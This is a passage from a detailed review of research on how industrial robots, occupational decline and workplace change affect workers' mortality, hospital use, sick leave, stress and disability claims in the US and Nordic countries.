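The researchers must have counted each hospital stay under every diagnosis on the record, not just the main one, because the average hospital had about 20,000 stays a year but the averages for eight separate groups of disease add up to about 31,000. Someone admitted for heart surgery whose notes mention depression appears to count as a mental health stay. Mental health stays would therefore fall if young people went to hospital less for any reason. Total stays did fall by about 2 to 3 percent among people under 35.

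### Deaths in middle age

In *Death by Robots*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) used death certificates to study working-age Americans between 1993 and 2007. They again isolated outside variation in robot exposure, and found that automation raised deaths from all causes among men and women aged 45 to 54. Automation was also associated with more deaths from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease, though the pattern differed by age and sex.

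Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, reports that each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to eight more deaths per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and four more per 100,000 women. The average area gained 2.03 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, according to O'Brien's (2023) slides on the research. That implies about 16 more deaths a year per 100,000 men of this age. About 540 per 100,000 died each year around 2000, so the increase is roughly 3 percent. In the median area, where the rise was 1.53 robots per 1,000 workers, the increase in deaths would be closer to 2 percent.

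The estimates for particular causes of death are larger in percentage terms. Ang and colleagues calculate that a 10 percent rise in exposure increases overdose deaths among men aged 45 to 54 by 1.8 percent, suicides by 0.9 percent and deaths from accidental injuries by 1 percent.

An earlier working paper by the same team, *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, found the largest increases in overdose deaths among men aged 30 to 54 in manufacturing counties. Deaths from all causes and from suicide also rose in this group. It estimates that the average increase in automation explains 12 percent of the national rise in overdose mortality between 1993 and 2007.

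Penn LDI describes this result as a 12 percent increase in overdose mortality, but robots accounted for 12 percent of the increase. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Automation of Jobs Fuels Overdose Deaths* attributes to automation nearly one in five overdose deaths among working-age men in manufacturing counties, and one in ten among women. These figures are probably also shares of the rise, not of all overdose deaths, because the original paper states its national result that way.

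As with mentally unhealthy days, the people who died may not have worked with robots. Losing jobs, income and health insurance is a more plausible cause of overdoses than contact with a machine. But that makes the effect of robots hard to separate from other causes of industrial decline, because car towns lost plants for many reasons in these years.

The opioid painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996, early in the study period. Industrial areas had many people with painful injuries from heavy work, so doctors there may have prescribed more of it whether or not factories bought robots. The European instrument doesn't remove this influence, because it still compares places with different industries.

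### Drug and alcohol deaths from 2005 to 2011

Gihleb and colleagues studied deaths in a later period and reached a similar conclusion about drugs and alcohol. With the European instrument, a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by 10.5 percent. The actual rise in robots would have increased these deaths by about 3 percent.

*Robots are driving US co-workers to substance abuse, mental health issues* (2022), the University of Pittsburgh's press release, reports an increase of 37.8 drug- or alcohol-related deaths per 100,000 people. This is the paper's direct estimate, made without the European instrument. The instrumented estimate, which underlies the 10.5 percent figure, is 41.4.

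Neither number can be right as a death rate. The paper gives the average rate of drug and alcohol deaths as 390.6 per 100,000 inhabitants, at a time when about 800 per 100,000 Americans died each year from all causes. *Age-Adjusted Drug Overdose Death Rates Among Workers Aged 16–64 Years* (2022), a note from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives an overdose rate of 42.1 per 100,000 workers in 2020, when the overdose crisis was far worse. Alcohol deaths are far too few to explain the difference.

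The percentages still hold if the researchers only used the wrong scale, such as deaths per million, but not if the data include other causes of death. There is some reason to suspect that they do, because the paper has 4,607 yearly area figures for drug and alcohol deaths but only 1,379 for suicides. The public database the researchers used hides small death counts to protect privacy, and drug and alcohol deaths were probably not common enough to be reported in so many more areas than suicides. Until someone corrects or explains the average, the 10.5 percent figure is weaker evidence than the work of O'Brien and colleagues.

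### Suicide

The press text also mentions a "slight increase in suicide rate", but Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect. They estimate a rise of 2.3 percent for one standard deviation more exposure, with a 95 percent range from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 12 percent. Their suicide data come from only 542 counties, so the study could neither establish nor rule out a modest rise.

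The later study therefore doesn't contradict the increase in suicides that O'Brien and colleagues found. One standard deviation of exposure was about equal to average exposure in 2005, so adding that much roughly doubled the average. If suicides among men aged 45 to 54 rise by 0.9 percent for every 10 percent more exposure, a doubling would raise them by about 9 percent, which is within the later study's range. The effect on the whole population would presumably be smaller and even harder to detect.

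### Differences between states

O'Brien and colleagues examined whether the link between robots and deaths varied with public policy. Penn LDI reports that, among middle-aged men, automation had less effect on overdose and suicide deaths in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The effect was larger in states with lower minimum wages or with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions.

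Medicaid may save lives by paying for addiction treatment, as the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College suggests. But states with generous Medicaid often also have higher minimum wages and stronger unions, and they differ from other states in income and education, so comparing states can't show which of these factors protected people. In the working paper, counties with more college graduates and stronger community ties also had fewer overdose deaths at the same level of automation.

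The working paper found that automation raised deaths more in states where doctors prescribed fewer opioids. This doesn't fit the usual account of the opioid crisis. If easy access to painkillers had turned job loss into addiction, the effect should have been larger where prescriptions were common. Illegal drugs may have mattered more in the states with low prescribing, or people there may have had poor access to doctors.

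## Hospital days, medicines and early deaths in Swedish registers

Swedish registers record each person's occupation, which American hospital records don't, and link it to later hospital stays, medicines and cause of death. Researchers can therefore follow the same people for decades, wherever they move or go for treatment. Hernnäs (2026), in *Mortality, morbidity, and occupational decline*, used these links to test whether people had worse health over the next 30 years if their 1985 occupation later lost more than a quarter of its jobs.

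These people were more likely to die early. The increase was 6 percent of the average death rate by one estimate and 19 percent by another that used a different method. Hernnäs explains the method and gives detailed results in a longer draft, *Mortality, Morbidity, and Occupational Decline* (2024).

### Occupational decline as a measure

Occupational decline is a fall in the number of people who do a particular job. Unlike an automation risk score, it counts only jobs that actually disappeared, but it doesn't show why. Hernnäs counts typographers and machine-tool setters as declining occupations, and machines could take over their work. But Hernnäs also counts textile workers, who faced competition from imports, and ministers of religion, whom neither machines nor imports replaced. The results therefore combine the effects of automation with those of trade, offshoring and changing demand.

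Hernnäs measured decline with American job counts because the Swedish ones are hard to compare over time. In 1985 Sweden sorted workers into about 1,400 occupations. A new system in the mid-1990s had 355, and researchers can follow 172 categories across the change. Statistics Sweden redesigned the list partly because some occupations had shrunk, so shrinking occupations were the most likely to be merged with others. If typists and secretaries shared a category, for example, growth in secretarial work could hide the loss of typing jobs.

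The American list of occupations changed much less. Hernnäs matched Swedish job titles to 401 American occupations and counted a title as declining if American employment in the matching occupation fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016. Hernnäs also controlled for official American forecasts from 1986, to focus on declines that few workers would have seen coming.

American job losses serve as an instrumental variable here because they are unlikely to affect a Swede's health except through something that happened in both countries, such as the spread of a new machine. The instrument mainly solves a measurement problem and doesn't remove differences between people who choose different jobs, since a typographer in Stockholm may resemble one in Chicago in ways that affect health.

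### The workers and their records

The main sample consists of 875,101 people who were 25 to 36 years old in November 1985, had a job and earned at least 21,800 kronor that year. About 109,000 of them, or 12.5 percent, worked in occupations that later declined in the United States. The oldest were in their mid-sixties when the study ended in 2015, so all deaths in the study were early.

| Outcome | Years covered | What the register records |
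|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1986–2015 | Date and all listed causes |
| Hospital stays | 1987–2015 | Days as an inpatient and main diagnosis |
| Sick leave | 1986–2015 | Absences longer than 14 days |
| Medicines | 2005–2015 | Prescriptions that people collected |

By 2015, 7.1 percent of the people in declining occupations had died, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the two groups. About three-quarters of the workers in declining occupations were men, compared with half of the others, and they had less education. Adjusting for sex, age, education, county, country of birth and earnings reduces the gap from 1.5 to 0.61 percentage points.

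Some jobs were also unhealthy long before they started to disappear. To allow for this, Hernnäs took people aged 25 to 36 in the 1960 census and calculated how often those in each occupation died or went to hospital between 1961 and 1985. With the full set of controls, which includes these figures, industry, broad type of occupation, expected lifetime earnings and past job growth, the gap is 0.32 points, about a fifth of the original.

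### Why the estimates are 6 and 19 percent

The gap of 0.32 percentage points is about 6 percent of the average death rate of 5.8 percent, with a 95 percent range from about 1 to 10 percent. This is the lower estimate, and it covers everyone whose occupation declined in the United States, including people whose occupation did not decline in Sweden.

The higher estimate is meant to correct for that mismatch. With all the controls, workers whose occupation declined in the United States were 30 percentage points more likely to be in one that also declined in the Swedish statistics. If the extra deaths occurred only among those 30 in every 100 workers, the effect on each of them must have been about three times as large, or about 1.1 percentage points (0.32 ÷ 0.30), which is 19 percent of the average. This estimate applies to workers whose occupations declined in both countries for a shared reason.

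Hernnäs considers the difference reasonable, because workers were probably worse off if their occupation shrank in both countries. But the larger estimate is probably too high, since it relies on the Swedish categories that made the American data necessary. Those categories put 39 percent of the sample in declining occupations, which Hernnäs calls an artefact of the reclassification.

Suppose that American decline raised the chance of decline in Sweden by 70 points, but the blurred categories show only 30. The correct calculation would then divide 0.32 by 0.70, and the effect on workers in declining Swedish occupations would be about 8 percent instead of 19. The 70 is invented, but any blurring of this kind pushes the higher estimate up. Using the Swedish categories without the American data gives a gap of only 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from zero, as we would expect if the categories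 mix declining jobs with stable ones.

The next table shows the lower and higher estimates for each outcome, with all the controls.

| Outcome | Average | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died, any cause | 5.8% | +0.32 points (6%) | +1.08 points (19%) |
| Died of heart or circulatory disease | 1.9% | +0.15 points (8%) | +0.51 points (26%) |
| Died of alcohol, drugs or suicide | 1.0% | +0.07 points (not clear) | +0.23 points (not clear) |
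| Ever stayed in hospital | 72.5% | −0.16 points (not clear) | −0.54 points (not clear) |
| Days in hospital per year | 0.73 | +0.04 (5%) | +0.13 (19%) |
| Collected mental health medicine | 37.9% | +1.07 points (3%) | +3.57 points (9%) |
| Total days of sick leave | 491 | −0.3 (not clear) | −1.0 (not clear) |

### Hospital days and sick leave

Workers in declining occupations were no more likely than other workers to go into hospital at some point during the 29 years. But nearly three-quarters of the sample did, so this measure can hardly distinguish a healthy group from an unhealthy one. The number of days in hospital is more informative, although the lower estimate is only about one extra day per person over the whole period.

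Hernnäs notes that people often spend time in hospital before they die, so the extra days may partly reflect the extra deaths. Those deaths probably don't explain the whole increase, because each would have to involve about 240 days in hospital for someone who died after 20 years. The estimate is imprecise, though, and its 95 percent range begins just above zero.

The extra hospital days also don't match the causes of death. Days for heart disease did not rise, and days for alcohol and drug problems showed no clear change. These conditions account for only about a tenth of all hospital days, so most of the increase must come from other illnesses. Differences in recording could explain some of the mismatch, because the hospital figures use only the main diagnosis while the death figures use every cause on the record.

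Long-term sick leave did not change. The estimate is fairly precise, with a 95 percent range that excludes an increase of more than about 3.5 percent. The lack of an increase is surprising in a group with more early deaths, but the register leaves out absences of two weeks or less, and people who leave the workforce may no longer qualify for sick pay. Umblijs and Østbakken suggest that workers who feel replaceable may also avoid taking time off. Hernnäs did not study disability pensions, which Norwegian researchers have used to follow workers in routine jobs.

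### Prescriptions from 2005 onwards

The lower estimate for mental health medicines implies that about one extra person in every hundred collected a prescription for an antidepressant, sleeping pill or similar drug. This result is less secure than it looks, because it appeared only after Hernnäs added controls for occupation and industry. With controls only for personal characteristics such as age, education and earnings, the two groups did not differ. The estimate for deaths, by contrast, shrank when she added the occupation and industry controls.

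The medicines register began in 2005, 20 years after the study's starting point, so it can't show whether these workers already took more medicines in 1985. It also excludes everyone who died before then. If declining occupations led to more early deaths among people with poor mental health, the survivors would look healthier than the group as a whole.

Prescriptions for painkillers and heart medicines did not rise. The draft reports a 5 percent rise in medicines for alcohol or drug abuse, but this category may also include treatments for quitting smoking, which the international classification of medicines puts in the same group. About 5.9 percent of the sample collected a medicine in the category, but only 2.3 percent collected one for alcohol abuse and 0.2 percent one for drug abuse, and neither of these narrower measures clearly rose. Many of the others may have been trying to stop smoking.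 If declining occupations had more smokers, that could also help explain the deaths from heart disease.

### Men, women and the lowest paid

Among men, deaths from heart and circulatory disease rose by 7 percent in the lower estimate and 27 percent in the higher one, both of borderline statistical significance. Among women, deaths from alcohol, drugs or suicide rose by 38 percent in the lower estimate and 137 percent in the higher one, and neither increase is likely to be due to chance.

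These percentages for women are large because such deaths are rare. Over 30 years, 0.52 percent of women died from these causes, and the lower estimate adds 0.2 percentage points. About 27,000 women worked in declining occupations, so this increase amounts to roughly 55 extra deaths. The 137 percent figure also has the scaling problem that affects all the higher estimates.

Hernnäs suggests that stress may be a stronger cause of alcohol abuse among women than among men. However, the difference between men and women in deaths from alcohol, drugs or suicide is not statistically clear, so the study doesn't show that decline increases these deaths only among women. Evidence of a difference in heart deaths is somewhat stronger, but the difference is clear only in the higher estimates.

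Hernnäs also ranked people by their 1985 earnings within their occupation. In the lowest-paid third, occupational decline raised the chance of an early death by about 1 percentage point, or 16 percent. The increase was 0.2 points in the middle third, and there was none in the top third. The higher estimate for the lowest-paid third is 33 percent. The lower estimates for each third are imprecise, but an analysis using each person's exact rank also found clearly greater harm among lower-paid people.

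Some of the low earners worked part-time or were already ill. Hernnäs compared low earners in the declining occupations with low earners in other occupations, so this could explain the result only if illness was already more common among those in the declining occupations.

### Differences between workers in the two groups

The controls removed four-fifths of the original gap in deaths, so a fairly small difference they missed could explain the rest. The controls cover the past health of each occupation, but not whether an individual smoked or was already ill in 1985.

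Hernnäs tested for such differences and found that workers in the two groups had parents with similar education and earnings, who were equally likely to have died before 65. Controlling for household income or marital status made little difference to the results. The effect was also larger in occupations that declined more steeply. Workers whose occupations lost more than half their jobs were 0.39 percentage points more likely to die, compared with 0.19 points for those whose occupations shrank by any amount, though the smaller estimate was not clear.

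A check on earlier deaths is harder to interpret. Between 1961 and 1985, people in occupations that would later decline were 1.9 percentage points less likely to die than others. Hernnäs argues that this strengthens the case that decline raised death rates, since workers in these occupations did not have higher death rates beforehand. But the gap is nearly six times the size of the main estimate, which shows how much death rates can differ between occupations for reasons other than decline. The check did not control for earnings, and differences in earnings may explain part of the gap.

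Most of the gap came from farming, forestry and manufacturing. Without those occupations, it fell to 0.6 points and was no longer clear. But about 61 percent of the workers in declining occupations in the main sample had manufacturing jobs, so leaving them out removes much of the group most relevant to the comparison.

Comparing siblings should remove many differences in upbringing. Hernnäs did this for 100,947 people with a sibling in the other group and estimated an effect on deaths close to zero. The estimate for these people was already close to zero without the sibling comparison, and the sample is too small to detect an effect of 0.32 points or rule one out. The check is therefore weak evidence either way, although the draft treats it as reassuring because comparing siblings barely changed the estimate.

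The main results also apply only to people who were fairly young in 1985. Among workers aged 37 to 48 that year, being in a declining occupation had no clear effect, and the 95 percent confidence interval excludes an increase in deaths of more than about 5 percent. Hernnäs suggests this is because older workers spent less of their careers in a declining occupation.

The estimates compare workers in declining occupations with workers in other occupations, but the decline may affect both groups. In the working-paper version, Hernnäs (2023) points out that people in other occupations may benefit if demand shifts towards their work or their relative status improves. If this improves their health, the estimates overstate the harm to workers whose jobs are disappearing.

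### Deaths after plant closures

Plant closures provide a better test of how job loss affects health, because healthy and unhealthy workers lose their jobs at the same time. Hernnäs cites research by Eliason and Storrie (2009) on Swedish closures, in which men's risk of death rose by 44 percent in the first four years, though the increase did not last. Women's overall death rate did not rise, but both sexes had more suicides and alcohol-related deaths in the short run.

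Browning and Heinesen (2012), in *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization*, studied Danish men with a strong attachment to work between 1980 and 2006. Job loss raised their risk of death overall and from circulatory disease. According to Hernnäs's summary, deaths rose by almost 80 percent in the year of the closure and 34 percent in the year after, and some extra risk remained 20 years later.

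Findings from hospital records are less consistent. An earlier Danish study, Browning, Dano and Heinesen's *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes* (2006), found no increase in hospital stays for stress-related disease, though its sample was large enough to detect quite a small effect. Swedish studies found more hospital stays for alcohol-related illness after closures. *Alcohol-related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (Eliason, 2015) confirmed an increase in alcohol-related illness and deaths, but its estimates were smaller than those in earlier work.

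These studies make it plausible that losing work can kill people even in countries with generous welfare systems. Loss of health insurance, a possible cause of deaths in the United States, can't explain the Nordic results. For most of the study period, Swedish patients paid no more than 1,500 kronor a year in fees, whether or not they had a job.

Job loss probably can't explain most of the deaths linked to occupational decline, though. If an extra one in five workers lost their jobs because of decline, and each then had a 44 percent higher risk of death for four years, total deaths over the 30 years would rise by only about 1 percent, assuming deaths were spread evenly. Hernnäs also cites American research in which the risk stayed 10 to 15 percent higher for 20 years after job loss. Even a 15 percent increase for that long would add only about 2 percent, compared with the lower estimate of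 6 percent for occupational decline.

The draft's own breakdown is consistent with this. About 65 percent of the difference in deaths came from higher death rates among people who still had a job the year before, and about 25 percent came from more time out of work. But this breakdown covers the whole original gap, including the part due to sex and education, so it can't show how much of the remaining 0.32 points came from losing work.

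### Small losses of earnings

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, used the same measure of decline to study Swedish workers' careers. Decline reduced average total earnings between 1986 and 2013 by no more than 2 to 5 percent. Affected workers earned less while employed, and spent less time employed and more time unemployed or retraining. Those who started at the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost about a tenth of their earnings, so the group with the largest increase in deaths also lost the most pay.

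Such a small average loss of income seems unlikely to raise deaths by 19 percent on its own. Hernnäs cites research finding that winning the lottery did not reduce Swedish players' risk of death, although an unexpected prize may affect health differently from a career that slowly gets worse. The draft suggests that people may also lose status or a sense of purpose. A car assembler who becomes a taxi driver may recover the lost pay and still feel less valued. The registers don't record such feelings, so this explanation remains untested.

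The average may also hide much larger losses among workers who can't easily change occupations. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (2025) separates generalists, whose skills suit several occupations, from specialists, who would lose more by switching. Generalists tended to leave routine work, and their later pay grew about as fast as that of similar people in other jobs. Specialists in routine work mostly stayed, and their pay grew more slowly. Hernnäs explains the deaths among low earners similarly, arguing that people with low skills in one occupation often have few good alternatives. But a specialist can be highly skilled and well paid, so the most vulnerable workers may not be the same in the two studies.

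## Injuries, stress and sick leave at firms that install new technology

Swedish registers show whose occupation shrank but not which employers bought new machines. Researchers in Norway, Denmark and France have linked data on firms' new technology to their workers' health records, so they can compare the same workers before and after the technology arrived.

### Sick leave after Norwegian factories buy robots

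Umblijs and Østbakken found that sick leave among Norwegian manufacturing workers increased by about 1.7 days after their firm introduced robots. The increase was larger for blue-collar workers, averaging about 5 days among those with routine tasks. An earlier version of the study reported similar increases of 1.5 days a year overall and about 4 days for blue-collar workers with routine tasks.

As with mentally unhealthy days, a few people could account for the whole rise in the average. If one worker in 50 develops a bad shoulder and is away for 250 days, the average rises by 5 days. The figures come from doctors' certificates, so they miss short absences. They don't depend on anyone's memory, unlike the sick days that German manual workers reported in the survey on smart equipment.

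Blue-collar and routine workers took more leave for diagnosed muscle and joint problems, which is surprising if robots take over the heavy lifting. Umblijs and Østbakken attribute the increase to repetitive strain. A worker who used to carry, weld and walk around may now spend the whole shift feeding parts into a machine. Their explanation fits the faster pace of work that Antón and colleagues found in European regions with more robots, although doctors' certificates don't record how patients' tasks have changed.

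Leave for injuries rose only among science and engineering staff, especially the maintenance engineers who work directly with the robots. These results show no sign that the machines were hurting production line workers in accidents.

The comparison workers are at firms that bought their first robot several years later, but the customs records that date each purchase may miss some early adopters. If a factory buys a foreign robot from a Norwegian dealer, the records list the dealer as the importer, so the factory appears to have no robot. Any such factory in the comparison group would make the estimated effect too small.

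The comparison of individuals leaves out people who changed employer or lost their job, which could bias the estimate in either direction. If firms with robots laid off workers who were often ill, those who remained would be unusually healthy, and the true increase in sick leave would be larger than 1.7 days. If the fittest workers found better jobs elsewhere, a larger share of those who remained would be people whose backs were already getting worse, and the true increase would be smaller.

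### Fewer injuries and more stress in Denmark

Humlum, Munch and Plato, in *Automation, Injuries, and Stress*, linked Danish firms' robot investments to individual health records. Injuries fell, mainly among production workers who had done heavy lifting and other physically demanding tasks before the robots came. Between 2000 and 2017, robots lowered the injury rate by 6.7 percent for the average worker in a physical job. However, workers had 28.1 percent more stress-related diagnoses after robots arrived at their workplace. The Rockwool Foundation, which released the report, also published a summary in Danish, *Industrial robots cause fewer occupational injuries, but more stress in the workplace* (2024).

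The harm is not necessarily four times the benefit, because the two percentages apply to different starting rates and seem to cover different groups. The injury figure appears to average over everyone in a physical job, including people whose employers never bought a robot, while the stress figure is for workers whose employers did. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 in every 1,000 physical workers are injured in a year and 10 in every 1,000 workers get a stress-related diagnosis. Robots would then prevent two injuries and cause about three diagnoses per 1,000 workers, but the balance would change with the real starting rates.

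Humlum and colleagues counted diagnoses, so their figure excludes people who sleep badly but never see a doctor. Workers may also have become more willing to seek help for stress, though this would affect the estimate only if it happened more at firms with robots. Their abstract doesn't specify which diagnoses count as stress-related or whether they come from hospitals, and it gives no results for disability benefits.

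The fall in injuries may be compatible with the Norwegian results, in which the health of blue-collar workers got worse. An injury is usually sudden, such as a back strained by lifting a heavy load, while muscle and joint problems often develop over months. A robot that does the lifting could prevent the sudden injury and still leave the worker with a sore shoulder from repeating one movement. Researchers could test this by counting muscle and joint diagnoses in the Danish records for the workers whose injuries fell.

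Stress also affected different people from the workers whose sick leave rose most in Norway. Humlum and colleagues found it among many types of employees throughout the organisation. A faster production line can't be the only cause if people who don't work on it are also affected. Fear of being replaced could cause them stress, as could the disruption of installing the robots and reorganising work around the machines.

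### Faster work in Danish health records

Some of the stress might come from growing orders rather than robots. Firms often invest in machines when orders are growing, and more orders can mean harder work for everyone. In *No Pain, No Gain* (2025), Hummels, Munch and Xiang measured how growth in a firm's sales affected Danish workers. The study isn't about automation, but it shows how much harm from a heavier workload researchers can detect in health registers.

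Like Gihleb and colleagues in their German analysis, they compared workers with themselves. They compared years when the employer sold more with years when it sold less, while the worker stayed in the same job. They also adjusted for the firm's number of employees, its capital per worker and its imported materials. If sales grow while these stay the same, each employee probably has more to do.

| Health record | Change when sales rise by 10 percent |
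|---|---|
| Bought antidepressants | +0.5% (borderline) |
| Bought medicines for heart disease or stroke | +0.5% |
| Went to hospital with a heart attack or stroke | +0.9% |
| Went to hospital with liver disease, a sign of alcohol abuse | +1.3% |
| Went to hospital with burnout | +3.9% |

Burnout here means hospital diagnoses such as "stressful work schedule" or a lack of relaxation and leisure. The increase was similar, at 4.2 percent, under a wider definition that adds conflict with a boss or colleagues. Both definitions exclude diagnoses related to the threat of losing a job. Workers also earned slightly more when sales rose, so money worries are an unlikely cause. The study therefore comes closer than the robot studies to separating the effects of workload and insecurity.

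Working hours rose too little to explain much of the harm. A 10 percent rise in a firm's sales added about 0.2 percent to each worker's hours, or three to four hours a year for the typical employee. Hummels and colleagues looked for signs that people were also working faster. When a firm's sales rose by 10 percent, it used about 6.5 percent more materials but recorded only about 3.7 percent more hours in total, so its staff used more material per recorded hour.

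This is indirect evidence of a faster pace. Wages rose with sales, which may have encouraged firms to replace labour with materials, for example by buying parts they used to make. Agency workers could also account for part of the gap if another company recorded their hours. Hummels and colleagues cite studies that measured individual output directly, including one in which Californian garment workers sewed substantially faster while their weekly hours barely increased.

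New technology may still account for part of the extra workload. The researchers did not separate sales growth due to higher demand from growth due to better productivity, which a new machine can raise. Adjusting for capital removes some of the machine's effect, but if a robot made the whole line faster, the extra sales would still count as sales growth.

### The delay before illness appears

Hummels and colleagues also followed workers after a large jump in their employer's sales, defined as a quarter when the difference between sales and the firm's own average was in the top tenth of such differences. They kept tracking people who later changed employer, which avoids the problem of leavers in the Norwegian study. The comparison group was workers whose firms had not yet had such a jump.

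Antidepressant use was clearly higher from two years after the jump, and heart medicine use from nearly three years after. Hospital visits for burnout were higher two and three years later. Heart attacks, strokes and liver disease showed no clear change in this analysis, so the evidence for them is weaker than the table suggests. The long-run results are also less certain, because few workers without a jump remain for comparison.

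The illness described in Purdue University's *New Study Shows Worker Health Declines as Sales Surge* may reflect a long period of pressure, because sales often stayed high for up to two years after the first jump. The summary, from the employer of two of the researchers, places the first harm "in the months immediately after a sharp increase in sales", but the detailed results don't support this. A study that follows workers for only a year after a robot arrives could miss harm from prolonged pressure.

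In the 2016 version, Hummels and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent rise in exports increased women's injury rates by 6.4 percent and their hospital stays for heart attacks or strokes by 15 percent. The final version used sales instead, and the comparable heart attack and stroke figure is 0.9 percent for men and women together, even though 10 percent more sales is usually a bigger change for a firm than 10 percent more exports. The samples and methods also differ, but the early figure is a poor guide to how much harm faster work does.

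Hummels and colleagues found that when exports rose, workers took fewer days of sick leave, although their injury rates went up. People may work while ill because the firm is busy or because they want the overtime. If Norwegian firms bought robots during a boom, the boom itself should therefore have reduced sick leave, which makes it less likely to explain the increase in sick leave in the Norwegian study.

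Growth in sales probably explains only a small part of the Danish stress result, though this result is more open to the objection because burnout does rise with sales. Even if stress-related diagnoses rise as steeply with sales as burnout does, a 28 percent increase in diagnoses would require sales to roughly double without more staff or equipment, and few firms grow like that when they buy a robot.

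### New software and new management in France

Firms that buy technology often reorganise work around it, and the Norwegian and Danish results combine the effects of both changes. Ben Halima, Greenan and Lanfranchi (2023) separated these effects in *Getting sick for profit* by linking a survey of French companies to their employees' sickness records. They compared companies that had adopted new computer systems, new management methods or both with companies where little had changed. Long sickness absences rose in companies that made both kinds of change and fell in those that changed only their management methods.

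Ben Halima, Greenan and colleagues (2017) describe an early analysis of 14,620 people at 4,030 companies in *Company organisational changes and long term sickness absence and injury leave*. The companies reported which computer systems and management methods they had used in 2003 and in 2006. The systems included intranets, databases and software for planning a whole company's operations. The methods included quality certification, just-in-time production and contracts that promised delivery by a deadline. A long absence meant at least 60 consecutive days off work with payments from the national health insurance.

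The researchers matched workers at companies that were changing with people elsewhere who were similar, including in their past health. The table gives the effect on the chance of a long absence in a year, compared with 2000–2002.

| Change at the company | During the changes, 2003–2005 | Afterwards, 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| New computer systems only | −0.7 points (borderline) | −0.8 points (not clear) |
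| New management methods only | −1.1 points | −1.7 points |
| Both | +2.6 points | +3.0 points |
| Both, women | +5.1 points | +2.5 points (not clear) |
| Both, men | +0.8 points (not clear) | +3.1 points |

These effects are large, since only about 5.6 percent of workers at the changing companies had a long absence in 2005, but they are based on fairly few people. About 1,200 workers were at companies that made both changes, so an increase of 2.6 percentage points is roughly 30 extra people with a long absence each year. If a third of those workers were women, as at the changing companies overall, the estimate of 5.1 points is about 20 extra women out of 400.

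The early definition of a long absence included maternity leave, which is a problem for the women's results in particular. Ben Halima and colleagues checked for this and found that younger women were not absent more often than older women. They suggest instead that women may see a doctor sooner than men with similar problems, or may have less influence over how a company introduces the changes.

The main finding was the same in the early analysis and the published article, but some results for men and women differed. In the early analysis, new management methods alone reduced women's long absences during the changes and afterwards, and had no clear effect on men's. In the final version of *Getting sick for profit*, they reduced absences for both sexes during the changes, but the benefit for women didn't last. In both versions, combined changes affected women first and men later. Managers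 and professionals were not harmed while the changes were under way.

Ben Halima and colleagues think that making two changes at once causes more disorder and more intense work, which leaves people less able to protect their health. A warehouse clerk can probably cope with a new stock system, or with a new promise to deliver within 24 hours, but may struggle when both begin in the same month. The study can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't measure the pace of work. Companies that make two changes at once may also be in trouble or growing unusually fast, and either could make people ill.

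New computer systems on their own did not increase long absences, so the harm from robots may also depend on what else a company changes when it installs them. Umblijs and Østbakken checked whether large investments in buildings affected their results, but a factory can also introduce tighter deadlines or a new shift pattern along with its first robot, and customs data would not record either. Asking robot buyers the French survey's questions about management would show whether sick leave also rises at factories that change nothing else.

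The French and Danish results conflict on age. In the Danish study, Hummels and colleagues found that a heavier workload did more harm to workers over 50, while *Organisational changes and long-term sickness absence and injury leave*, a working-paper version of the French study, reports that older employees seemed protected from serious harm. In that version, only 3.7 percent of workers at the companies undergoing change were 56 or over. Older people in poor health may already have stopped working, which could explain the apparent protection.

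The early French analysis included only people who stayed with the same company while it changed. The comparison for the years after the changes has about 40 percent fewer observations than the one for the years during them, presumably because many people had left by then. According to *Getting sick for profit*, the most vulnerable employees were more likely to leave after the changes, voluntarily or not. Their later illnesses cost a new employer or the public insurance system money, so the company that made the changes pays only part of the cost.

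## Disability benefit claims in Norway and the United States

A worker who is too ill to return from sick leave may eventually claim a disability benefit. A claim requires a health problem, but it also depends on whether the worker is eligible and decides to apply, so claims can rise when jobs are scarce. Altindag and colleagues cite an estimate that the Great Recession led Americans to file nearly one million additional applications for Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI). About 42 percent of these led to benefits, so many of the applicants were ill enough to qualify but would probably have kept working in a stronger economy.

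The findings of the main Norwegian and American studies seem to conflict. Norwegians in routine jobs were more likely than other workers to be receiving a disability pension 15 years later, while American areas that gained more robots had fewer applications for disability benefits.

### Norwegian workers in routine jobs

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk (2021), in *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway*, used registers to follow 416,003 men and 376,413 women who were aged 33 to 52, had a job in November 2003 and were not already on a disability pension. They checked who was working or receiving a pension in 2018, and who had died by 2019. Norway grants disability pensions to people whose ability to earn has permanently fallen because of serious illness or injury, most often a mental health problem or a muscle or joint condition.

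The researchers ranked occupations by a routine task intensity score, which adds ratings for routine manual and mental tasks and subtracts ratings for non-routine ones, such as analysis or dealing with people. It is meant to capture the risk of outsourcing as well as automation. The table shows what happened to workers whose 2003 occupation scored one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Average | No controls | With controls | Between siblings |
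|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability pension, men | 10.5% | +3.3 points | +1.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Disability pension, women | 17.8% | +5.3 points | +2.0 points | +1.7 points |
| In work, men | 86.0% | −2.8 points | −2.0 points | −1.5 points |
| In work, women | 81.9% | −5.0 points | −2.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Died, men | 3.6% | +0.44 points | +0.24 points | +0.24 points |
| Died, women | 2.4% | +0.33 points | +0.13 points | +0.14 points (not clear) |

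With controls for age, education, being single and having no children, the increase in disability pensions is 18 percent of the average for men and 11 percent for women.

The last column compares brothers with brothers and sisters with sisters. It includes 186,369 men and 158,524 women, which makes it much more informative than the sibling check in the Swedish study of occupational decline. The estimates are only slightly smaller than those with ordinary controls, so family background is unlikely to explain most of the result. But siblings also differ in health, and a boy who was often ill may have left school early and ended up on an assembly line while his healthy brother went to university. Bratsberg and colleagues adjusted for education, but their only measure of health in 2003 was whether someone already had a pension.

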